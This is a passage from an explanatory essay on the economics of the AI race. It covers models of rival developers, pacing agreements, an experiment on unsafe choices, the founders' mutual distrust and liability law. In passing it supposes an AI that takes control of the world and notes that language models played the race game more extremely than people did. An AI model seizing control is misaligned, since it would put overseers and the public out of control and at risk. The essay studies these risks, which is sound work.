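The value of winning falls as more firms join and the danger rises. It reaches zero at the critical market size, and beyond that size firms race for something they expect to be bad for them. An invented example shows how this can be rational. The winner gets a prize worth 100, but if doom occurs, every firm loses 300, whether or not it took part. The risk of doom is 16 percent with one firm and rises by four percentage points with each additional firm. Every firm in the race is equally likely to win.

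| Firms in the race | Risk of doom | Expected value of winning | Last firm to join: result if it stays out | Last firm to join: result if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −48 | −20 |
| 3 | 24% | 4 | −60 | −47 |
| 4 | 28% | −12 | −72 | −66 |

The critical size here lies between three and four firms. A fourth firm can expect to lose 12 even if it wins. But if it stays out, it loses 72 on average, because the other three still race and create a 24 percent risk of doom. If it joins, it loses 66 on average, because a one-in-four chance of the prize slightly outweighs the danger it adds. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's creators, gave the same reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy. She said that since a catastrophe would affect firms outside the market too, "they may as well participate and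 hope to be the one that wins".

All four firms would be better off if nobody built anything. But an agreement not to build would be fragile, because a firm that broke it and built alone could expect to gain 36. If the risk were above 25 percent even with only one firm building, that firm would lose by building. The firms would then be in a stag hunt, where each holds back if it trusts the others to do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, impatient firms race if the risk is low enough, whatever they expect the others to do.

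The reasoning depends on how much danger the newcomer adds. If the fourth firm raised the risk of doom to 30 percent instead of 28, it would do better to stay out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the shared catastrophe cancels out when each rival compares its options. In the example, the 24 percent risk from the other three firms cancels out because the fourth firm faces it either way, but the four points it would add do not. A developer that says the race would go on without it may be right, but it still has to account for the risk it would add.

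### More rivals and more money

Polborn is an author of both the 2025 and 2026 models, which differ on how the number of competitors affects safety. In both, a lone developer is safer than two rivals. In the 2026 model, each additional firm increases the danger, and Gan also finds that each developer races harder as their number grows. In the 2025 model, two rivals are usually the worst case when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, and additional developers make everyone more careful.

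The difference probably comes from the models' assumptions about when a cut in safety does harm. In the 2025 model, the least restricted system can cause the catastrophe even if its maker doesn't win the contest. A player therefore weighs the full extra danger against the absolute gain in its chance of winning. For a player that becomes 10 percent stronger, that gain is 2.4 percentage points against one rival but only 1.8 against three. Which model fits better depends on the kind of disaster. An AI that takes control of the world would probably have to be the most capable one, so a company's carelessness would matter most if it won. But an AI can help a terrorist make a weapon even if its developer is in third place.

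According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence closer, but its effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical market size. With few firms, more resources can make the result safer, because each firm expects to benefit if it wins, so it has something to protect, and it can afford more safety work alongside its work on capabilities. In a crowded market, more resources raise the risk, probably because richer rivals bring a bad outcome closer, which makes each firm more anxious to win.

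Suppose a firm has 100 units of resources and must spend 60 on speed to keep up with its rivals, leaving 40 for safety. Then every firm's resources double. If the rivals put all their new resources into speed, the firm must spend 160 to keep up, so it still has 40 for safety even though its systems are advancing much faster. If the rivals divide the new resources as they divided the old, the firm can spend 80 on safety. A government that taxed or rationed computing power to slow a dangerous race could therefore make it safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms were in it. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

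The model gives more reason for hope about restraint by a single company than Anthropic saw when it dropped its promise to pause. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they no longer need as much speed to keep up. Gan also finds that rivals slow down, but only part of the way. OpenAI's two-week halt in August 2026 hardly tested this, because it was not a lasting commitment, and a rival that expects a pause to end soon has little reason to change its plans.

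The model also explains why a company might race and ask for rules at the same time. A common limit would relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so a firm could sincerely want one out of self-interest. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), published in September 2026, six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, described OpenAI as both racing and asking for limits. But a firm seeking regulatory capture would make the same request, so the request alone does not settle whether that charge is true.

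### People in the same position

Real people may behave differently from what a model's assumptions imply. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested this with people recruited online. The researchers paired them, gave each the role of a company developing a technology, and had both choose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round.

A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

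The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

These rules give each player a strong incentive to choose Unsafe when the other plays safe. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each earns 59 points. If both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 90 percent, each can expect only about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who never does wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 points even at the highest risk level.

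The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then searched the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for other patterns. Patterns found this way are less reliable than a successful prediction, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some patterns that arose by chance.

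The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly 27 to 34 percent. The higher estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the lower one, from an analysis that left out players' first moves, was not significant (p = 0.113).

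Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy an opponent's unsafe choices than that falling behind makes them reckless. The race models also depend on such imitation, since in them one team's cut to safety leads to another's.

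The experiment does not show that competition caused the unsafe choices. It had no comparison group of people playing without a rival, and the Unsafe option paid more in every round even without the final prize. The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, while the worst dangers of AI would harm other people too.

The participants played for small sums and had no investors, no shares and no theory about the future of humanity, yet many of them still took risks when an opponent did. The structure of a race may therefore be enough to produce some recklessness in people with no special motive for it. The game doesn't show how large the effect would be in a company. Executives answer to boards and lawyers, have safety staff who can object, and spend months on decisions that the participants made in minutes. Larger sums could make executives more careful or more reckless. The results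 also depend on who plays. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models played the same game, found that the models followed more extreme strategies than people.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), tying with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments carried on as before. They still considered five risks more than 10 percent likely to end in catastrophe with practical countermeasures in place. Competition was not among them, so the experts apparently thought that countermeasures could reduce the risk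 it poses.

The survey is weaker evidence that competition causes haste. The description the experts received already included the claim that racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so they were judging how much harm racing would do. The description also covered rivalry between states.

### When competition rewards care

Choi and colleagues found that competition can make firms wait too long as well as release too early. In their model, two firms choose between releasing a product now and testing it privately first. If the products are built in similar ways, one firm's release shows whether the other's product is safe as well, so each would like its rival to go first and take the risk. When the danger is moderately low, the advantage of being first outweighs the benefit of waiting, and both may release too early. When the danger is higher, each may wait to learn from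 the other, even where the two would earn more if both released. When the danger is very high, neither releases early, which is also what they would choose as partners.

The firms in this model can withdraw an unsafe product and stop further harm. This assumption is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for an AI system that thieves have copied or that has already helped someone build a weapon. A rival may learn too late from a failure that cannot be undone.

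Customers also give developers a reason to be cautious, since a business will not keep paying for a coding assistant that deletes its files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that this kind of safety spending is hard to separate from spending on a better product, and argues that fierce competition should produce plenty of it for many types of accident. But the paper also argues that the race for market dominance forces developers to think in the short term, so they neglect research into rare catastrophes even though such research might serve their long-term interests. As evidence, it cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous abilities.

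*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more pessimistic about markets, citing social media, where healthy competition failed to stop the spread of recommendation algorithms and addictive content that harm users and society. The comparison works best for free consumer products, whose users may enjoy what harms them. A bank that buys an AI agent can ask for test results and write penalties into the contract, but it will mostly ask about dangers to itself.

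There are some signs that safety has become a selling point. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column, Thorbecke (2026) describes safety as a new area of competition and says that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat it as a side issue. But that is a columnist's opinion, and the claims that caution helps a developer attract and keep researchers are about employees rather than customers. Figures on how many customers leave a developer after a safety failure would be better evidence, but they are hard to find. Even with them, it would be difficult to tell whether customers left because of the danger or because a rival had released a stronger model.

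A hypothetical example shows when the risk of losing customers would outweigh the gain from launching early. Suppose that launching a month early raises a company's chance of winning a $10 billion market by five percentage points, a gain worth $500 million. Skipping a month of tests makes a public failure four points more likely, and such a failure would cost $5 billion in lost customers. The expected loss is therefore $200 million, so the company launches early. It would wait if a failure cost more than $12.5 billion, if the tests lowered the chance of failure by more than ten points, or if its rivals were so far behind that launching early improved its chance of winning by less than two points.

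Customers can therefore make a company careful about failures that are fairly common, easy to notice and easy to trace to their source, if they can easily switch suppliers. But the switching costs that make it valuable to win customers early also make it harder for those customers to leave after an accident. In a rare catastrophe, owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If skipping the tests added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy a $300 billion company, its owners' expected loss would be $300 million, less than the $500 million they could expect to gain by launching early.

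## How beliefs about the danger decide whether rivals race

Rivals can compete without racing to build a dangerous system. If two companies both believe that building it would probably ruin the builder too, and each trusts the other to believe this, both can hold back while competing as hard as ever for customers. On this diagnosis, developers hurry because they believe that the danger is small, that they would handle it better than their rivals, or that someone will build the technology whatever they do, and the same companies in the same market would show restraint if their beliefs were different.

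### Racing when speed may not pay

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, has argued along these lines since 2022. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people who fear someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world and destroys humanity often respond by trying to first build one that would take control without destroying humanity. She thought trying to prevent anyone from building such a machine also deserved consideration.

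In an article for Time the following year, she explained why the comparison with an arms race is misleading. In an arms race, a country can win by building more weapons than its enemy. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the wrong choice even for a selfish developer. Whether rushing is the wrong choice depends on details that the word "race" leaves out, such as how much slowing down improves safety and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person thinks Bob might sprint and reasons, "I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

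Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest. Chess champions might play chess with determination at an event that gives prizes only for checkers. Likewise, several cities might hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing another city pull is not a good enough reason to pull. Developers use the race to justify putting other people at risk and not seeking an agreement. These justifications hold only if speed is in the rivals' interest, and the fact that the rivals are going fast does not prove that it is.

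Her argument shows that racing could be a mistake, but whether it is one depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be compared with the benefit of winning.

### The chance of doom at which restraint becomes possible

People usually call the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a classic case, and the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, makes the same comparison in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain the other will keep theirs.

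*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* tests this label with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build a superhuman AI. If neither builds, both get 0. If one side wins and keeps control of its AI, it takes W from the other. The winner loses control with probability q, and then both sides get D, a negative payoff for doom. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI matters.

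| What happens | Payoff to one side |
|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 |
| It builds and its rival does not | (1 − q)W + qD |
| Its rival builds and it does not | −(1 − q)W + qD |
| Both build | qD |

When both sides build, their chances of winning and losing cancel out and only the risk of doom remains, so both always prefer that neither builds. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when building alone is also better than the payoff of 0 from neither building. This happens when (1 − q)W + qD is above 0, or equivalently when q is below W/(W − D).

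Above that threshold, a side that expects its rival to hold back also prefers to hold back, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, D is −9W and the threshold is W/(10W), or 10 percent. The threshold falls to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on Twitter that mutual restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but making a powerful AI is the same act as "firing" it, so if a rival secretly builds one and keeps control of it, retaliation comes too late. By the essay's formula, 50% is the right threshold only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

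Many published estimates of the chance of doom are close to 10 percent. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10 percent or more, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said only that it is "not zero". Grace's article in Time cites her 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, in which nearly half saw at least a 10 percent chance that machines of high-level intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, people in the field fall on both sides of the line, and a fairly small change in beliefs could move many of them across it.

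The factor of nine is as open to dispute as the probability. One reader of the essay objected that a winner might get to use the universe's resources for its own values, and that an executive who would otherwise die of old age might see winning as the chance to live more or less forever. For someone who thinks doom is only twice as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 33 percent.

### When each company trusts itself more than its rival

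In the essay's game, both sides agree on a single risk, whoever builds. Companies tend to think better of themselves than that. In an invented case, winning is worth 100 to each of two firms, losing costs 100 and doom costs 900. The payoffs then depend on how much risk a firm sees in its own project and in its rival's:

| Risk the firm expects | Builds alone | Both build | Rival builds alone | Game | How sure it must be that the rival will hold back |
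|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% from either firm | 50 | −45 | −140 | Prisoner's dilemma | Certainty is not enough |
| 12% from either firm | −20 | −108 | −196 | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 20% from either firm | −100 | −180 | −260 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 5% from itself, 20% from its rival | 50 | −105 | −260 | Prisoner's dilemma | Certainty is not enough |

When both firms put the risk at 20 percent, building alone means an 80 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 percent chance of losing 900, which averages −100. Neither firm wants to build if the other holds back. But if its rival builds, a firm averages −260 by holding back and −180 by building too. Holding back therefore leaves it 80 worse off if its rival builds, and building leaves it 100 worse off if its rival holds back. Holding back is the better choice if the firm thinks there is at least about a 44 percent chance that its rival will hold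 back too.

Now suppose each firm still puts its rival's risk at 20 percent but believes its own engineers have cut theirs to 5 percent. Building alone is worth 50 again, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm also has more to fear from its rival, because holding back while the rival builds now leaves it 155 worse off than building too, compared with 80 before. At most one firm can be right that it is the more careful, but neither has to be lying or reckless for both to race.

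Whether a firm wants to build alone depends only on how dangerous it thinks its own project is. Public statements about the danger of AI are therefore a poor guide to how a company will behave. An executive who sees a 10 percent chance that AI ends in catastrophe is presumably thinking of the whole industry, and may think the risk from his own company is much lower.

One confident firm is also enough to start a race. If the first firm puts everyone's risk at 5 percent, it builds regardless of what the second firm does. Even if the second firm puts everyone's risk at 20 percent, it builds too once it knows that the first will, because its payoff is −180 if it builds and −260 if it doesn't.

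Dislike of a rival makes losing to it seem worse. As the essay points out, the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, so fear of defeat can't by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does mean that a firm needs more trust in its rival before it will hold back. If the loss from defeat were 300 instead of 100, a firm that put the risk at 20 percent would have to be 62 percent sure that its rival would hold back, up from 44. Enmity also made the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but here it does so by making firms demand more assurance.

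### Three levels of danger

The firms in the essay decide only once, while real developers can watch each other and change course. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied what difference this makes in two papers published in summer and autumn 2026.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. A disaster would end the profits of both. A firm keeps going as long as more progress raises its profits faster than it raises the danger. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 4 percent and carry a 3 percent chance of disaster, it continues. Once the chance reaches 5 percent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm can see at once what the other does, the first can stop safely because it knows that its rival will notice, face the same calculation and stop as well.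 The competing firms still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not without limit.

This good outcome requires each firm to be sure that the other is rational. The paper also considers firms that suspect their rival might be the kind that never stops, in a setting so dangerous that both would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. With little trust, they always race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

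Greater openness does not always help in the middle case. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither will stop early. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is even faster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and the risk depends on how far ahead it is. Whether the firms race at top speed or keep pace with safety research depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race indefinitely from a safe starting point.

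Two cutoffs divide the possibilities. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's capability, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

When the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race, and they would not want an agreement to pace because both earn more by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, both would prefer to pace, but either racing or pacing can sustain itself. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. Against a rival that never slows, the firm earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing throughout, which is enough to keep the race going. Above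 1, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't, so permanent racing can no longer sustain itself.

The middle region is the stag hunt again. The upper region has no counterpart in the essay's basic game, where a side whose rival builds always does better by building too. The essay's author acknowledged in a comment that this changes if the loser's AI can also cause doom. Each side then prefers to hold back when the risk is high enough, regardless of what the other does.

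Faster safety research favours restraint in this model because the firms give up less by waiting when safety catches up quickly. If the hazard beyond the safe level is constant, raising safety research from half to three quarters of top speed halves both cutoffs, so a race that was possible at a hazard of 0.9 no longer is. But if capabilities are already far beyond the safe level, safety would take so long to catch up that the firms keep racing.

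Both firms in the model know the true hazard, but no real developer does. A company acts on its own estimate of the hazard, so one that thinks it is low will race even if the true hazard is high enough for everyone to benefit from pacing.

### Models that rivals cannot see

In the middle region, firms keep pacing because each expects its rival to respond if it speeds up. Internal deployment weakens the threat of a response. The last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a fixed delay between when a firm gains new capabilities and when it deploys them. The capabilities earn money, create risk and become visible to the rival only after that delay.

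A firm that secretly breaks an agreement to pace can therefore build up a lead before anyone notices. Suppose a firm doing safety research advances at half its top speed, and models stay hidden for six months. By the time the rival sees the first sign of cheating, the cheater is ahead by three months of full-speed work. If both then go at top speed, the rival never closes the gap. The longer models stay hidden, the larger this lead and the greater the temptation to cheat.

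How much secrecy matters depends on the hazard. If the hazard is low, the firms will not pace even if models stay hidden only briefly. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, they can pace however long models stay hidden. In between, as long as the hazard never climbs too high, they can pace only if models stay hidden no longer than a certain limit. Racing together remains possible however long models stay hidden.

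Developers already use models internally well before release, and this secrecy weakens the promises that Anthropic has made conditional on its competitors' progress. The paper suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting evaluators from an organisation such as METR work inside the company. These evaluators would help even without the power to stop anything, because a rival that learns of cheating sooner can respond before the cheater's lead grows.

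### Companies founded on distrust

Developers can keep racing even where restraint would serve them better if they believe that AI is inevitable or that it is safer in their own hands. In the invented case, a firm that put the risk at 20 percent would hold back if it were 44 percent sure that its rival would too. A firm that is certain someone will build anyway puts that chance at zero, so it builds, which gives everyone else a reason to think that building is inevitable. Believing that the technology is safer in its own hands has the same effect on a firm as the 5 percent estimate in the table. Both beliefs were present when OpenAI was only an idea.

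On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails from a lawsuit Musk later brought and from OpenAI's own posts. That December, the two men and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit.

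Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes similar remarks. Musk worried about what would happen if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recorded his concern that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship". Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, then a newcomer, "to try to kill it".

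The founders then came to suspect each other in the same way. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes a long-running dispute between Musk and Altman over who should run OpenAI and prevent an AI "dictatorship". A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). By then, Musk had long since founded a competitor, xAI.

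Anthropic began in a similar way, when Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to start it in 2021. According to the website Frontier Voices, Amodei was not convinced that OpenAI had "a real and serious conviction" about safety. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* attributes to the company a fear that less careful developers would otherwise set the pace. Anthropic later gave the same fear as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei also called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable".

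The emails are strong evidence that beliefs were a cause. They were private and written before OpenAI had a product, customers or investors expecting a return, so commercial pressure can hardly explain them. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it consists of later accounts that flatter the company. In both cases, ambition may have come first, since people who want to lead such an important project will usually find a reason to distrust whoever is ahead.

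Whatever the motive, distrust of the leading developer led people to start new companies. People who feared Google founded OpenAI, and people who doubted OpenAI founded Anthropic. In most of the race models, each new competitor makes haste more likely, so beliefs about the danger affect the race partly by adding competitors. It is harder to say how much of today's competition would disappear without these beliefs. Google was already in the field, and a technology this profitable would probably have attracted other companies, though perhaps some years later.

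### Ideology as the cause

Others go further and argue that beliefs explain why developers want to build artificial general intelligence at all, as well as why they hurry. In a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace this goal to a group of overlapping movements. These include transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, those who promise that AI will bring utopia and those who warn of extinction have more in common than they admit, because both regard superhuman AI as the decisive event in history and want the right people in charge of it.

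Their paper also links the pursuit of general intelligence directly to unsafe releases. Engineers can test a tool built for a definite task by checking whether it does that task, but nobody can write such a test for a system that is supposed to do everything. The resulting products can't be properly tested, however long developers spend on them. Gebru and Torres would prefer developers to build systems with a limited, stated purpose.

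In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes a near-religious belief in artificial general intelligence inside the company. She argues that the mission of building it was also useful to OpenAI's leaders, because it attracted talented people, justified amassing enormous amounts of money and computing power, and was vague enough to mean whatever the company needed at the time. The conviction that OpenAI had to build it first encouraged the company to bet on ever larger models, and the rest of the industry followed.

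In Grace's account, developers misjudge their own interests, whereas Gebru and Torres think developers' beliefs determine what they want. An agreement between companies would not satisfy Gebru and Torres, because it would leave the developers' goal unchanged. Keep the Future Human, an essay against building artificial general intelligence, names several motives, including profit, especially from replacing paid workers. It adds that "each racer is banking on being the best holder of that power".

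The ideological account fits the founding emails well, but it fits less well with the people who share the ideology and want to stop. Many of the most insistent calls for a slowdown have come from the same movements, so believing that superhuman AI is enormously important cannot be enough to make someone hurry. The builders and the campaigners seem to differ in how likely they think disaster is and how far they trust themselves to avoid it. The ideology also doesn't explain why companies with more ordinary ambitions, such as Microsoft and Meta, spend so heavily on AI. It may better explain why the race began and why its goal is so grand than why a particular model gets a week of testing.

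### Ordinary disagreement or a real trap

Some people think developers go fast simply because they believe the danger is smaller, or the benefits larger, than their critics do. They argue that executives would die in a catastrophe like everyone else and would share in the cures, longer lives and wealth AI might bring, so their private interests are already fairly close to the public's. Most executives want profits and market share, not control of the world. Some pressures also slow development, since a politician who blocks a new technology gets the credit while everyone shares the harm caused by the delay.

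This view can hold in the invented case. Suppose the risk of doom were 2 percent and losing the race left a firm only 50 worse off, because even the losers would benefit from the winner's discoveries. A firm could then expect to gain 6.5 from a race, more than the 0 it would get if nobody built. Two firms with these beliefs would not be trapped, because neither would want to stop.

Those who see a trap reply that many leaders who keep building do not hold such comfortable beliefs, and that competition makes these worried leaders take risks they would otherwise refuse. Without competitors, they would want to spend a year or two on testing before completing a very powerful system. With rivals close behind, each firm considers only the risk it adds to what others are already creating, and weighs that against the difference between healthy profits and bankruptcy. Each addition looks small, but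 the next firm treats it as part of the existing risk, and the least worried firm sets the starting level. People who hold this view do not necessarily want a permanent ban.

The sceptics argued that if companies wanted to slow down together, they would lobby for rules that bound everyone and go as fast as they could in the meantime. The sceptics knew of no such lobbying, and concluded that the companies probably did not want to slow down much.

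The lobbying began in 2026. In January, at the World Economic Forum, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, according to Fudenberg and Koh. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which urged the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. On 12 September, nine days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that both rivals supported him.

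By the sceptics' own test, this is evidence of a trap, though asking for rules commits the companies to little and they might profit from them. But the change also supports the sceptics' emphasis on beliefs, because competition had not weakened by the summer of 2026, while the evidence of danger had changed. Altman told reporters that the break-in at Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and soon afterwards he said publicly that developers might have to pace themselves. The sceptics' account fits a company that thinks the risk is low. As the company's estimate of the risk rises, it becomes trapped because it begins to want a restraint that it cannot achieve alone.

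The companies' disagreement is also narrower than the word "pause" suggests. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that most signers of the letter want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, but want to prevent a sudden and much greater acceleration. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher he quotes, compares pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour. Firms would give up less by agreeing to pacing than by agreeing not to build at all, so less fear of disaster should be enough to persuade them.

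In the same January conversation, Amodei explained the difficulty by saying that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In a pure stag hunt, an agreement wouldn't need enforcement. Each firm would keep its promise as long as it could check that the others were keeping theirs, because building alone would be bad for it. Enforcement is necessary only if some firm would still gain by cheating, which means it expects to build the technology safely enough by itself.

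## Harm to outsiders, and how much haste it explains beside competition

A developer can judge the danger correctly, have no rivals and still release too early, because an accident would mostly hurt other people. If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, even one that cared only about profit would have a reason to test for longer.

### A monopolist in a hurry

Suppose one company has the only AI model of its kind, and each month of testing costs it $100 million in profit. An accident would cost the company $5 billion in repairs and lost customers, and would do another $50 billion of harm to outsiders. The first month of testing lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and each later month lowers it by half as much as the month before.

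If the company bears only its own losses, the first month of testing saves it one percent of $5 billion, or $50 million. That is less than the month costs, so the company launches immediately. If it had to compensate everyone, the same month would save it $550 million, and it would test for three months. The table gives the expected saving from each month of testing, in millions of dollars, under different legal conditions.

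| What the company pays after an accident | First month | Second month | Third month | Fourth month | Months it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own $5 billion | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Everyone's losses, $55 billion | 550 | 275 | 138 | 69 | 3 |
| Everyone's losses, but it has only $30 billion | 300 | 150 | 75 | 38 | 2 |
| Its own losses, and the outsiders' losses in one case out of four | 175 | 88 | 44 | 22 | 1 |

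Competition can't explain the missing months, because there is no competitor. A public owner might give more weight to the outsiders' losses, as some critics of capitalism argue, but a private company has little financial reason to do so unless the law makes it pay for them.

Outsiders also share in the benefits of a new technology, so a developer that ignores them may delay too long. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created. If each month of delay also cost the monopolist's customers $500 million in benefits, the first month of testing would cost society $600 million and save $550 million, so an immediate launch would be right. A developer that ignores outsiders therefore hurries too much only when the harm it ignores is larger than the benefits it ignores.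 That is more likely for a model that could help someone start an epidemic than for one that sometimes writes bad code. The risk of a catastrophe also strengthens the case for delay, because the harm may be permanent while most of the benefits would only be postponed.

### Where the courts fall short

In most American accident cases, the victim has to show negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts treat an industry's usual practices as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as conclusive evidence. If every developer cuts its tests to a week, that becomes easier to defend in court, so competition can weaken the legal pressure that is supposed to restrain it.

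Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for applying the rule to the training and deployment of advanced AI. Victims would no longer have to prove that a competent developer would have tested for longer, which is hard while experts disagree about how to test.

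Even strict liability adds no further deterrence once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. The economist Steven Shavell described this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company worth $300 billion has as much to lose from an accident that does $300 billion of harm as from one that does $3 trillion, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent the larger accident than the smaller one. After the worst accidents, there might be no courts and no one to sue.

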